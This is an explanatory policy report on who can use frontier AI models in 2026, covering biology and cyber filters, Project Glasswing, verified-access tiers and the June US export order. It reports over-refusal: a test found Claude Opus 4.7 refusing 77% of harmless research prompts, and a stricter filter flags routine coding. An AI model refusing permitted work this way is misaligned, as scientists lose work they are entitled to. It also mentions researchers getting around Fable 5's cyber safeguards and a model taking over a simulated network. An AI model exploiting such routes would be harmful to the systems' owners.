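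Fable 5 was released in June, so if open-weight models lag by about four months, one of equal capability would have been expected around October. For simpler requests there may be no lag, since DeepSeek-V3.1 already answers nearly all of BioTIER's hazardous prompts, so the lag matters mainly for hard problems.

A delay of a few months can be worth having if defenders use it. In a July statement on open-weight models, Anthropic argued that a capable model might help someone turn a pandemic virus into a weapon quickly, while defence would take years even in the best case. If that is right, nobody could finish preparing in four months. The filter would still be of some use, because as long as closed models stay ahead, attackers have to work with models that are a few months behind and lack the newest abilities, whose dangers people understand least.

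Anthropic favours compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, rather than a ban on open-weight models. It accepts that the tests would have to be global to work.

It also thinks that new training methods, including some from its own research, may make open-weight models safer. If the leading open-weight developers made their models harder to misuse in biology, the filters on closed models would prevent more misuse, because an attacker whom a closed model refused would have no equally good model to turn to.

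### What a restriction has to achieve

These considerations fit into one inequality. Over a year, a restriction does more good than harm if

*N* × *s* × (*p* − *q*) × *H* > *C* + *D*

where the terms mean the following:

- *N* is the number of serious attempts to cause a catastrophe in which someone would use the model if they could.
- *s* is the share of those attempts in which the restriction actually keeps the model's help from the attacker.
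- *p* is the chance that such an attempt succeeds with the model's help.
- *q* is the chance that it succeeds with the best substitute, such as an open-weight model, the fallback model or a search engine. If the attacker gives up instead, *q* is zero.
- *H* is the harm from one success.
- *C* is the cost to honest users in lost time, paperwork and abandoned projects.
- *D* is the harm that the blocked research would have prevented, for example through a vaccine that now arrives late.

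Nobody knows these values, so this example uses invented ones to show which matter most. Suppose there are ten serious attempts a year, the restriction works against half of them, and one success would do $1 trillion of damage. The restriction costs 5,000 researchers $5,000 each, or $25 million, and blocks defensive work worth another $10 million, so it must prevent more than $35 million of expected harm to be worthwhile. Suppose also that an attempt using only the internet has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success. The first two rows of the table multiply that chance by 1.4 and 3.5, roughly the increases that Hong's and Zhang's teams measured, although neither measured a whole attack.

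| Chance with the restricted model | Chance with the best substitute | Expected harm prevented | Worth its cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 (internet) | $20 million | No |
| 3.5 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 (internet) | $125 million | Yes |
| 3.5 in 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 (open-weight model) | $25 million | No |

The last two rows assume an equally dangerous frontier model and differ only in the substitute. A filter can therefore be worth having when a model comes out but not a few months later, even if neither the filter nor the model changes.

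The same calculation applies each time a company tightens a filter. Turner describes RefusalBench, a test by a company that sells AI tools for biology. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 77% of the test's harmless research prompts, up from 33% for the previous version, but caught no more of the dual-use prompts. At least on that test, the extra strictness increased *C* and probably *D* without any benefit.

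If one successful attack would instead do $10 trillion of damage, with nothing else changed, the restriction would be worth its cost in all three rows. People who fear the worst pandemics can therefore reasonably support filters even when the evidence of uplift is weak. But if the restriction leaves attackers with an equally good substitute, *p* − *q* is zero, and the restriction doesn't reduce the expected damage however large the disaster would be. A worse pandemic also raises *D*, because a vaccine or test that the restriction kept researchers from developing could have saved more lives.

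## Project Glasswing and access for security researchers

Software companies can often repair a dangerous flaw within weeks, while a vaccine may take years, so a head start of a few months helps defenders more in cybersecurity than in biology. In April 2026 Anthropic tried to give defenders such a head start with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company gave the model to a selected group of defenders instead of releasing it publicly, in a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair important software before attackers had an equally capable model.

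### Why Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a working way of using it. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview was good at finding vulnerabilities, but that its skill at building exploits worried Anthropic most. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) describes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which the model took over an entire simulated company network, which nobody was defending, in three of ten attempts. No earlier model had succeeded.

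Anthropic also had no filter it trusted to keep these skills from attackers. In May it said that no AI company had safeguards strong enough to release such a model. Claude Fable 5, the first such model it released to the public, came out in June with its cybersecurity filters on.

Some critics suspected that the warnings were marketing. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (11 June 2026) reviewed the public evidence and combined about 15 cybersecurity tests, most of which measure exploit building, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead.

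Epoch was much less sure that Mythos Preview was better than older models at finding flaws. Serious vulnerabilities reported by 21 large organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing had also paid for extensive searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, had already used several AI scanners. Only one of the five findings Mythos Preview gave them was a real vulnerability, and it was minor. Epoch thought the model's clearest practical advantages were fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws mattered.

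This difference affects how fair the restriction is. The jump in exploit building supports Anthropic's decision to keep the model from attackers. The uncertain gain in finding flaws suggests that excluded defenders lost less than the headlines implied, since they could still search their code with public models, although they did lose time checking false alarms.

### Who got access

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named 11 outside partners at the launch on 7 April. Nine were large technology companies: Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon Web Services, the chip designers Nvidia and Broadcom, and the network and security firms Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike. The other two were the bank JPMorganChase and the non-profit Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations, which Anthropic did not name, also got access because they build or maintain critical software. They could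 use the model to search their own code and open-source code.

Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Partners had to share what they learned with one another only "to the extent they're able". Anthropic itself had to report publicly within 90 days.

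On 2 June Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that, for most of the partners, an attack could affect more than 100 million people. Favouring such partners is a sensible way to protect the most people with limited staff, but it puts small countries at a disadvantage. Norway has fewer than six million people, so even a flaw that shut down every hospital there would affect far fewer than 100 million.

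The table shows what happened to the main groups that Anthropic left out at first.

| Group | Access in April | Later access |
|---|---|---|
| CISA, the US civilian cyber defence agency | None | Mythos Preview in June |
| ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | None | Mythos 5 by September, but not the newer 5.1 |
| Small open-source projects | Maintainers could apply through a separate programme | Credits from a new fund in August; individual applications from October |
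| Independent researchers | None | Individual applications from October |
| University groups | No route of their own | Applications as organisations from October |
| Chinese and Russian companies | None | None |

CISA's absence was odd because the agency advises banks, power plants and other essential services on cyberattacks. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the National Security Agency, which also conducts hacking operations, was already using the model, and that the Commerce Department's AI testing centre was reportedly evaluating it. CISA had lost more than a third of its workforce, and Axios could not establish whether the turmoil there had delayed access. When CISA got the model in June, the White House had not set clear rules for using it, according to Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026).

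ENISA negotiated for about three months to get access to Mythos 5, partly because a US government order in June cut off foreign access. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reported that Britain's AI Security Institute, one of the first foreign bodies to test Mythos, had also not received version 5.1. Public agencies outside the United States may therefore have to negotiate again whenever Anthropic releases a better model.

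Excluding a company also affects its customers. Anthropic's rules bar Lenovo, a Chinese firm that sells computers worldwide. People who use those computers benefit when Microsoft fixes Windows, but Lenovo cannot use Mythos to search its own software for vulnerabilities.

### What a head start is worth

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models the choice as a game in which the AI company moves first by deciding how long defenders have exclusive access to the model. Defenders must then find a flaw, write a patch, test it, release it and wait for users to install it. An attacker only has to find the flaw, either directly or by studying a published patch, and build an exploit.

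Because the attacker's route is shorter, giving both sides the same stronger model at once can leave defenders worse off than before. Defenders benefit from being more capable than attackers for a while, but the company has to weigh this against the drawbacks of delaying release. Landolt and colleagues took their estimates of each side's abilities from a panel of language models, so their general argument is more reliable than any exact period they calculate.

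The length of the lead depends on how soon competitors have comparable models. On 2 June Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have them in six to 12 months, which would give the first partners a lead of eight to 14 months from 7 April. The hypothetical example below assumes an eight-month lead and follows two flaws that defenders find on the same day.

| | Web browser | Hospital scanner |
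|---|---|---|
| Defenders find the flaw | 1 May | 1 May |
| The maker learns of it | 1 May | 1 July |
| The maker releases a repair | 15 May | 1 October |
| Most users have installed it | 1 June | 1 March 2027 |
| Attackers get an equally capable model | 7 December | 7 December |

The browser's users are safe six months early, and a longer lead would not protect them further. The hospitals are exposed for almost three months after attackers catch up. Their exposure may last five months, because an attacker could start studying the repair in October. They would be safe if the lead lasted until March, or if they could install the repair in two months instead of five. To protect hospitals, a company therefore has to pay for faster repairs or keep other defenders waiting longer.

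### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Anthropic's first progress report, also called *Project Glasswing* (2026), came out on 22 May, halfway through the 90 days. About 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities. Mozilla had found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 in an earlier version.

Open-source projects, many of them maintained by volunteers, had a harder time. Some asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write fixes. Few findings lead to a fix, according to Anthropic's latest figures, which cover Mythos Preview and other Claude models up to 2 November.

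| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without outside review | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Known to be repaired | 629 |

Maintainers had repaired about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic reported. The backlog is also growing. About two months earlier, Anthropic had counted 26,153 possible flaws and 421 repairs, according to Garrity (2026) in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. Since then, Claude has found nearly 12,000 more possible flaws, while maintainers have repaired 208. Anthropic may have missed some repairs, but even a released repair protects only the users who install it.

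In May, Anthropic said serious flaws took an average of two weeks to repair. That figure presumably covers only finished repairs, and maintainers had repaired 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported. Most of these flaws were still unrepaired almost seven months into the head start.

Outsiders cannot fully check these results, because publishing an unrepaired flaw would help attackers. Anthropic publishes a digital fingerprint of each finding so that anyone can later confirm that Anthropic didn't alter the details. Garrity, who works for a company that sells vulnerability data, found problems in the public parts. Claude had rated 91.5% of the flaws as serious, while maintainers gave that rating to 51.3% of the same flaws. The dashboard listed 421 repairs, but the detailed ledger listed only 202. Eighteen flaws had a repair before Anthropic reported them, which may happen more often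 as the backlog ages.

Large companies with paid security staff coped much better. Mosk compared Glasswing's large partners with Chinese and Russian technology companies, which could use other AI models but never had access to Mythos. The partners more than doubled the number of vulnerabilities they disclosed, relative to the excluded companies, and took no longer to fix them. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of Mythos, because the partners also received credits and might have spent more on security anyway.

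Mosk also found that the share of the partners' disclosed flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds, from 1.4%. The number of exploited flaws did not change, so the share fell only because the partners disclosed more flaws. This does answer one worry about Glasswing, that disclosing many more flaws would lead attackers to exploit more. Mosk interprets the result as a sign that defenders reached flaws before attackers did. That is plausible, but a fall in the number of exploited flaws would be stronger evidence.

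Glasswing has therefore helped most where a company could act on what the model found. In *Introducing Project Glasswing*, the Linux Foundation's chief executive, Zemlin (2026), argued that maintainers needed free access so that the best security tools would not stay with organisations that have "the cash and the headcount". Free access removes the cost of the tools, but it doesn't give volunteer maintainers more time to test repairs.

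Anthropic responded in August with $35 million in credits for open-source security, partly for repairing flaws (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). The credits may help because Claude can draft repairs, but a maintainer still has to check whether a repair breaks something else.

### Three levels of verified access

By May, Anthropic had opened a Cyber Verification Program for security professionals whose work its filters interrupted. At first it covered only the less capable Opus and Sonnet models. On 6 October, Anthropic added Mythos models and divided access into three tiers. The table gives the rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

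| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main uses | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming suspected flaws | Authorised break-in tests and exploit building | Authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit for organisations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
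| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |

An independent researcher can apply for Defense Access with a paid subscription and a passport or other official photo ID, and may have to take a live selfie. Approval covers work on bug bounties, which are rewards that companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws. These terms are much better than those offered to biologists. The retired virologist in Leeds, who had no clear route to verified access, could apply on her own if she studied malicious software instead.

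Individuals cannot get the two higher tiers, however experienced they are. A freelancer whose work involves building exploits would have to join or set up an organisation. A new testing firm without accreditation or similar proof must show that it registered at least a year ago. Filters may sometimes block permitted work even for approved users, and approval does not remove the biology filters.

Universities can apply for every tier, but they fit the second one awkwardly. Although Anthropic names researchers who study attacks among its intended users, its lists of evidence describe companies' own testing teams, commercial testing firms and government teams. A university laboratory might have to present itself as one of these, and everyone it approves would need a background check.

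The US government helps review every application for Specialized Access. A team that tests the power grid in France, for example, needs a favourable review from both a foreign government and a foreign company. Glasswing members move into this tier without a new review for current models, so the choices Anthropic made in April still determine who starts with the most access.

Under the October version of its rules, Anthropic also considers whether a government could force an applicant to hand over its access, and is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. That caution is reasonable, but it seems inconsistent with the National Security Agency's early use of Mythos Preview.

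### The experts outside the programme

In *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2026), the security specialist Bruce Schneier and co-author David Lie objected that 50 companies cannot replace the expertise of the whole research community. They expected the model to be weakest on unusual software, such as medical devices, industrial controls and regional banking systems, because it had seen less of that code in training. An attacker or defender who knew such a system well could make up for this weakness, but Anthropic had given few of these defenders access. Schneier and Lie called for funded access for academic and civil-society researchers.

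Mosk's data give this objection some support. Outside researchers who had worked only on the partners' code reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code. They were just as likely to stay active. Outsiders evidently search code that the chosen companies don't, and they did so with weaker public models. Nobody has measured how much more they would have found with Mythos.

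A reader of the essay replied that wider access increases the risk of abuse, and asked what would happen when professors shared the model with their students. As a hypothetical example, if each approved organisation had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that someone would steal or misuse its access, the chance of at least one incident in a year would be about 5% with 50 organisations and 18% with 200. With 10,000, an incident would be almost certain. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to eventually need the most advanced tools.

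But one incident need not be a disaster, because Anthropic can cut off a user it catches and the tiers limit what a stolen account can do. The reply is therefore a strong argument against giving every graduate student tools for building exploits, but a weaker one against letting a medical device specialist check suspected flaws. Anthropic seems to have accepted much of this, since six months later Defense Access offers outside specialists roughly what Schneier and Lie wanted, except the funding.

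Anthropic also helps more defenders without letting them use the model directly. Since August, it has let companies on its Enterprise plan have Mythos 5 scan code they own and return a list of flaws with suggested repairs. They cannot ask it to build an exploit. This helps a hospital supplier check its own product, but it doesn't help an academic who suspects a flaw in somebody else's.

At the launch, Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually be best suited to run large security projects of this kind. Eight months later, the company still decides who gets access to its models and can withdraw that access at its "sole discretion".

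## Exclusion by nationality and country, and the US order of June 2026

A government can overrule an AI company's decisions about access. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

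The US order lasted 18 days. AI companies' own restrictions by country are older and still in force, and China has drafted controls on exports of its AI technology. Such rules can depend on where people are, what citizenship they hold or who owns their employer, and each of these criteria excludes a very different group of scientists.

### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday and, according to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026), had 90 minutes to take the models down. The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. An official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, and that the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, while the government strengthened its own defences.

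The two sides disagreed about the danger. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein reports in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that other public models had the same abilities. It later tested several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from China, and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that they could reproduce the researchers' results. If that is right, the order kept very little from attackers.

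Some observers suspected a political motive. Anthropic had been in a dispute with the Pentagon since early in the year over limits on military use of its models (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Rozenshtein noted that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar abilities.

Access came back in stages.

| From | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
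|---|---|---|
| 9 June | General public in supported countries | A small group of approved organisations |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | Approved US organisations, including their foreign staff |
| 1 July | General public in supported countries | Approved US organisations, with foreign partners still waiting |

The exemption letter of 26 June, quoted in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026), let listed organisations use Mythos 5 together with "their foreign national employees". The government had evidently given more weight to a trusted employer than to nationality. For a few days, a French engineer at an approved American power company could use Mythos 5, while an American professor could not use even the model with more safeguards.

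Commerce withdrew the remaining restrictions on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a stricter cybersecurity filter. Anthropic said the new filter would wrongly flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, so some of the burden of the settlement fell on scientists of every nationality who write software.

The immediate loss to research was probably modest. Fable 5 had been out for only three days, and older models such as Claude Opus 4.8 kept working. Biologists lost the least, because Fable 5's filters already sent most of their questions to Opus 4.8. Mathematicians and programmers had to go back to a weaker model. Rozenshtein pointed out that restricting Anthropic's foreign staff could also keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

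Security specialists objected most publicly. Two days after the order, 54 of them signed an open letter asking the government to lift it and to assess AI risks openly in future, as Poireault (2026) reported in *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic's Frontier AI Models*. They argued that finding insecure code is a basic function of any good coding assistant, and that defenders were losing the best tools while adversaries advanced. Some signatories worked for companies that sell security products and had a commercial interest in getting the models back, but the letter's technical claim about coding assistants matched Anthropic's later tests.

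### The law behind the order

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licences for exports of sensitive technology that also has civilian uses. The department can do this by publishing a rule and inviting comments, or by sending one company a private "is informed" letter, which takes effect at once. It had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

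These letters get less scrutiny inside the government too. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that other agencies had not reviewed the Anthropic order, S&P Global (2026) reported. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences but don't have to approve an "is informed" letter.

Bloomberg published the letter to Anthropic on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions cited in the letter. The first allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, and the second concerns military intelligence users in a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The second provision is a strange basis for an order that also stopped a hospital researcher in Toronto from using Fable 5.

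Export law already applied to some people inside American laboratories. If an engineer in Texas gives controlled source code to an Indian colleague in the same office, the law treats this as an export to India, known as a deemed export. Permanent residents of the United States and certain people with protected status, such as refugees, don't count as foreign persons under this rule.

The June order extended this idea to people who only use a model. They see Fable 5's answers but not the parameters or code that make up the technology. Commerce had said in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology is not the same as releasing it. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that three of the department's advisory opinions, from 2009 to 2014, treated remote use of software as outside export controls. In January 2026 the House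 of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under those controls. There would have been little need for the bill if Commerce already had that power.

The government's best reply is that a customer can steal part of a model by collecting its answers, a practice called distillation. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese companies of this. But the rules on deemed exports don't cover compiled programs, even though a skilled engineer can reconstruct something like the source code from them. Distillation is also a reason to worry about customers who send millions of questions rather than a postdoctoral researcher who sends 50 a day.

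Rozenshtein suggests a narrower theory, under which a dangerous answer is itself controlled technology because it contains information needed to build a cyberweapon. That could justify controls on some outputs. But to justify a ban on all foreign use, the government would also have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block those outputs.

An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the Commerce Department had exceeded its authority. A week later the department told Anthropic that a licence was "no longer required", in a letter quoted by Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

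The government can still threaten companies with formal action. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary process in which companies can show the government a new model up to 30 days before release and agree on "trusted partners" for early access. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the process. On 26 June another AI developer gave its new models first to a small group of partners at the government's request. A scientist outside such a group may therefore have to wait for access even without a formal order.

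### What a lasting rule would have meant for laboratories

A permanent version of the order would have excluded a large part of the American scientific workforce. In 2024, temporary visa holders made up 41.9% of doctoral students (about 131,000) and 58.3% of postdoctoral researchers (about 41,000) in science, engineering and health at US universities. These figures come from *Demographic characteristics of graduate students, postdoctoral appointees, and doctorate-holding nonfaculty researchers*, published by the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, a federal agency.

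In a research group with five doctoral students and two postdocs, about three of the seven would be foreign on average. If universities assigned researchers to groups at random, about one such group in 87 would have no foreign members. Real groups are less evenly mixed, but most group leaders would still have had to choose between a tool that some of their researchers could not use and no tool at all.

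Dividing a laboratory this way would also be hard in practice. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide for employers, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, warns that the restriction could apply when foreign staff reach a model indirectly, through a coding tool or an automated system that passes on their requests. If an American student built Fable 5 into the group's shared analysis software, a Korean student might have broken the law by running it.

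Some universities would probably have refused the models for everyone. In 2018 Stanford's head of export compliance told Axios that Stanford, Harvard and MIT did not accept export-controlled work, because all students had to be able to take part (*Trump administration's proposed export controls could hinder tech research*). Under that policy, foreign and American students would have lost access equally. Companies without such a policy could have kept the models for their American staff, so universities would have fallen further behind industry.

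American law has exempted open academic research from many deemed-export rules since the Cold War, as Mayer Brown (2026) explained three months before the order. But the exemption is meant to protect the exchange of scientific knowledge, so it might not have covered the use of a company's secret model, even for research the scientists intended to publish.

Many of the people affected would have been starting careers in the United States. Federal figures reported in Jauregui-Volpe's *New Data Show U.S. Retains Significant Share of Foreign Science and Engineering Talent* show that 32,650 of the 44,450 temporary visa holders who earned science and engineering doctorates in the country between 2017 and 2019 were living there in 2023. The AI critic Gary Marcus feared that the June order would persuade Chinese-born researchers at American AI companies to return to China. The order lasted 18 days,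 too short to show how many would have left, but any who did would have taken with them far more expertise than a chatbot could have given them.

Anthropic could not check nationality, so Americans lost the models too and had a reason to complain, which gave foreign researchers some protection. Verified access could weaken that protection. If companies checked most scientists' passports, as Anthropic already does for some security researchers, the government could exclude foreigners without cutting off Americans.

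### Country lists and ownership rules

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a list of countries where people may use their models. China, Russia, Iran and North Korea are on neither list. A company can leave a country out without a government order and without considering individual applications from scientists there.

These lists depend on location, so a Chinese chemist in Boston can use Claude, but an American chemist on a research visit to Shanghai can't. Companies can estimate location from an internet address, phone number or payment card, which is much easier than establishing someone's citizenship. Users can fake these signals, as the scientists Anthropic blocked in September had done.

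Anthropic also bars companies that are majority-owned, directly or indirectly, by firms from unsupported regions. Anthropic argued in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) that Chinese law could force such companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that they could use foreign subsidiaries to get around the country list.

On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft would cover the deployment of restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' use of a Chinese model through a website, an app or a programming interface. The US Commerce Department treated that kind of use as an export in June.

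The Chinese draft also exempts technology that developers have already made public through open-source releases or papers. A university in Brazil could keep using the Chinese open-weight models it has already downloaded. Future open-source exports would still need a licence, though the process would be simplified. If the final rules allow officials to delay new releases, scientists who rely on Chinese models because American companies exclude them could also have their access delayed by the Chinese government.

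### Location, nationality and ownership as signs of risk

The table applies each test on its own to five hypothetical researchers. "Nationality" means the definition of a foreign person in the June order.

| Researcher | Location | Nationality | Ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian at a hospital in Toronto | Allowed | Barred | Allowed |
| Chinese postdoc in Boston on a temporary visa | Allowed | Barred | Allowed |
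| Chinese citizen in Boston with permanent residence | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| American at an American company's laboratory in Shanghai | Barred | Allowed | Allowed |
| American at the Californian subsidiary of a Chinese company | Allowed | Allowed | Barred |

Nationality is the weakest sign of risk. The Canadian and the postdoc in Boston work under the rules of institutions that can supervise and dismiss them, and a temporary visa doesn't make anyone more likely to misuse a model. A foreign government can put pressure on its citizens abroad, for example through their families, but that pressure doesn't stop when they get permanent residence. The June order would therefore have missed many of the people who could be pressured this way, as well as every dangerous American.

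The rules for dangerous microbes rely less on nationality. They let a Chinese scientist who passes a security check work with anthrax in an American laboratory, so it is hard to see why the same scientist should not be allowed to ask Fable 5 for help with a statistics problem.

Location is a better sign of risk than nationality, because a government has most power over laboratories on its own territory. It can inspect their computers, take their results and order their staff to work on something else, regardless of the staff's nationality. A country list also makes large-scale use less dependable for a hostile state, since the company can close the state's accounts whenever it discovers them. But the list treats a children's hospital in Shanghai the same way as a military institute. It also hinders honest scientists more than state weapons programmes, which have more reason to disguise their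 location and better means of doing so.

Ownership is the closest test of who controls what the model produces, because a parent company can tell a subsidiary to hand over its results or to collect answers for training a rival model. The test is therefore well suited to preventing commercial copying. It is a much weaker guide to biological danger, since Anthropic's rule would exclude a Chinese-owned maker of cancer drugs even if all its scientists worked in California. The threshold is also crude, because a shareholder with 49% may have as much influence as one with 51%, and most universities have no shareholders.

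### The case for exclusion and the pull of open-weight models

Governments have a serious reason to act before they have proof of harm. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, contrasts two approaches. Under the first, a government restricts a model only if the model adds to what adversaries can already do. Under the second, it restricts any model with a sensitive ability, whether or not others have it. Hoefer acknowledges the case for the second approach, because a government can't take back an ability that has spread, and by the time it is sure a model offers something new, it may be too late.

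The second approach is also easier to run, because officials can test a single model to see whether it has a given ability. To decide whether a model adds anything, they need up-to-date knowledge of every comparable model in the world. Hoefer worries that agencies will choose the broader approach because it is easier, whether or not it is right. Almost every frontier model has some ability that officials could call sensitive, so foreign scientists could lose access to most of them.

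Open-weight models weaken the case for exclusion, as they do the case for filters. A ban can at best delay the problem, as Schneier on Security's *The Anthropic “Fable” Saga Proves* (2026) argued in June. In cybersecurity even the delay may be short, since two evaluations found that Chinese systems had already caught up with the best American models, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). If so, a state hacking team excluded from Claude would lose little, and Anthropic could no longer see what the team was doing.

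The June order gave scientists in allied countries a reason to switch to open-weight models too. They had broken no rule, but they lost a tool without warning because of a dispute between an American company and its government. A laboratory in Lyon planning a five-year project, for example, has good reason to prefer a slightly weaker model that no foreign official can switch off. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic relations, judged that the episode angered Europeans while Chinese competitors gained ground. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* describes renewed calls for countries to control their own technology.

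When excluded people switch to weaker models, the gap in quality holds back cancer researchers as well as attackers. Defenders of exclusion might answer that a restriction should have this effect, but their argument works only for attackers. If open-weight models are nearly as good as the restricted ones, exclusion does little harm to honest scientists and prevents little misuse. Both effects grow as the gap widens, and whether exclusion is worthwhile then depends mostly on how many of the excluded people are dangerous.

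That share must be tiny for tests as broad as nationality or country. Anthropic found mostly ordinary civilian science when it looked at activity linked to what it called adversarial state institutions, which warrant far more suspicion than a country's scientists as a whole. The United States also has a narrower tool, a blacklist of foreign organisations that exporters can't supply without a licence. Front companies can evade it, but a blacklist of military institutes would not restrict children's hospitals. By Kessler's hearing in July, his bureau had added no names to the blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008.

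## Free seats, research credits and public computing

Scientists who are not blocked by a filter or nationality rule still have to pay for the model. A premium Claude subscription normally costs $100 a month per team member, so a research group of ten would spend $12,000 a year. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began offering academic scientists free or heavily discounted subscriptions, while the American and British governments gave researchers time on public computers. These schemes make it cheap to start using frontier AI, but they provide far less of it than the companies' own researchers use.

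### Anthropic's seats and credits

On 27 August 2026 Anthropic offered scientists around the world 10,000 Claude seats for one year. A standard seat is free instead of $20 a month, and a premium seat, with five times the usage limit, costs $15 instead of $100. According to Anthropic's *Claude Team plan for scientists*, applicants must lead a research group at an accredited university or non-profit institute, in the natural sciences, mathematics, computer science, engineering or a related field. Anthropic reviews most applications within five to seven working days. The leader can then add postdocs and students, for up to 25 seats per group. If every group filled its 25 seats, the offer would cover 400 groups.

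Checking only the leaders saves Anthropic from vetting every student, but a doctoral student whose supervisor has no interest in AI can't apply. The offer's legal terms, also titled *Claude Team plan for scientists* (2026), add smaller obstacles. Applicants need a valid payment method even for free seats. Usage beyond the limit costs full price, and after 12 months the plan renews automatically at Anthropic's price at that time. Biologists and chemists also get less from a seat, because they can use only the Opus models for professional research unless they pass a separate verification.

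Groups that need more than a seat provides can apply to AI for Science, which gives credits for using Claude. When the programme began in May 2025, it gave successful applicants up to $20,000, according to UBC's *Anthropic’s AI for Science Program Opens for Applications* (2025). The limit is now $50,000 per project. In July, Anthropic (2026) invited applications on rare genetic diseases, with credits to last six months. Anthropic's *AI for Science expands to foundations and research institutions* (2026) reported in October that the company had supported hundreds of projects, and it listed 20 partners around the world. The Australian National University (ANU, 2026), which wants to improve the diagnosis and treatment of disease, announced in April that it had joined along with three other Australian research institutions.

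Anthropic chooses the recipients "in its sole discretion" after scoring the applications and checking them for biosecurity concerns. Residents of China, Russia, Iran, Sudan and several other places can't apply. Recipients must take part in surveys and interviews that Anthropic can study. Applicants also accept that Anthropic may have developed similar ideas itself, and they waive any claim over the resemblance. Sponsors of competitions often ask for such a waiver, but Anthropic, unlike most of them, runs a biology laboratory that might pursue the same idea.

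The seats are a modest gift for a company of Anthropic's size. At list prices, 10,000 free standard seats are worth $2.4 million a year, and 10,000 discounted premium seats would be worth $10.2 million. In October Anthropic announced on its *Partnerships* page that it would commit $150 million over three years to the Genesis Mission, a US federal initiative to speed up scientific discovery with AI. The seats for the whole world are worth at most about a fifth of the $50 million a year committed to this one country's programme. The comparison leaves out the AI for Science credits, which narrow the difference by an unknown amount.

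### OpenAI's lottery and its queue

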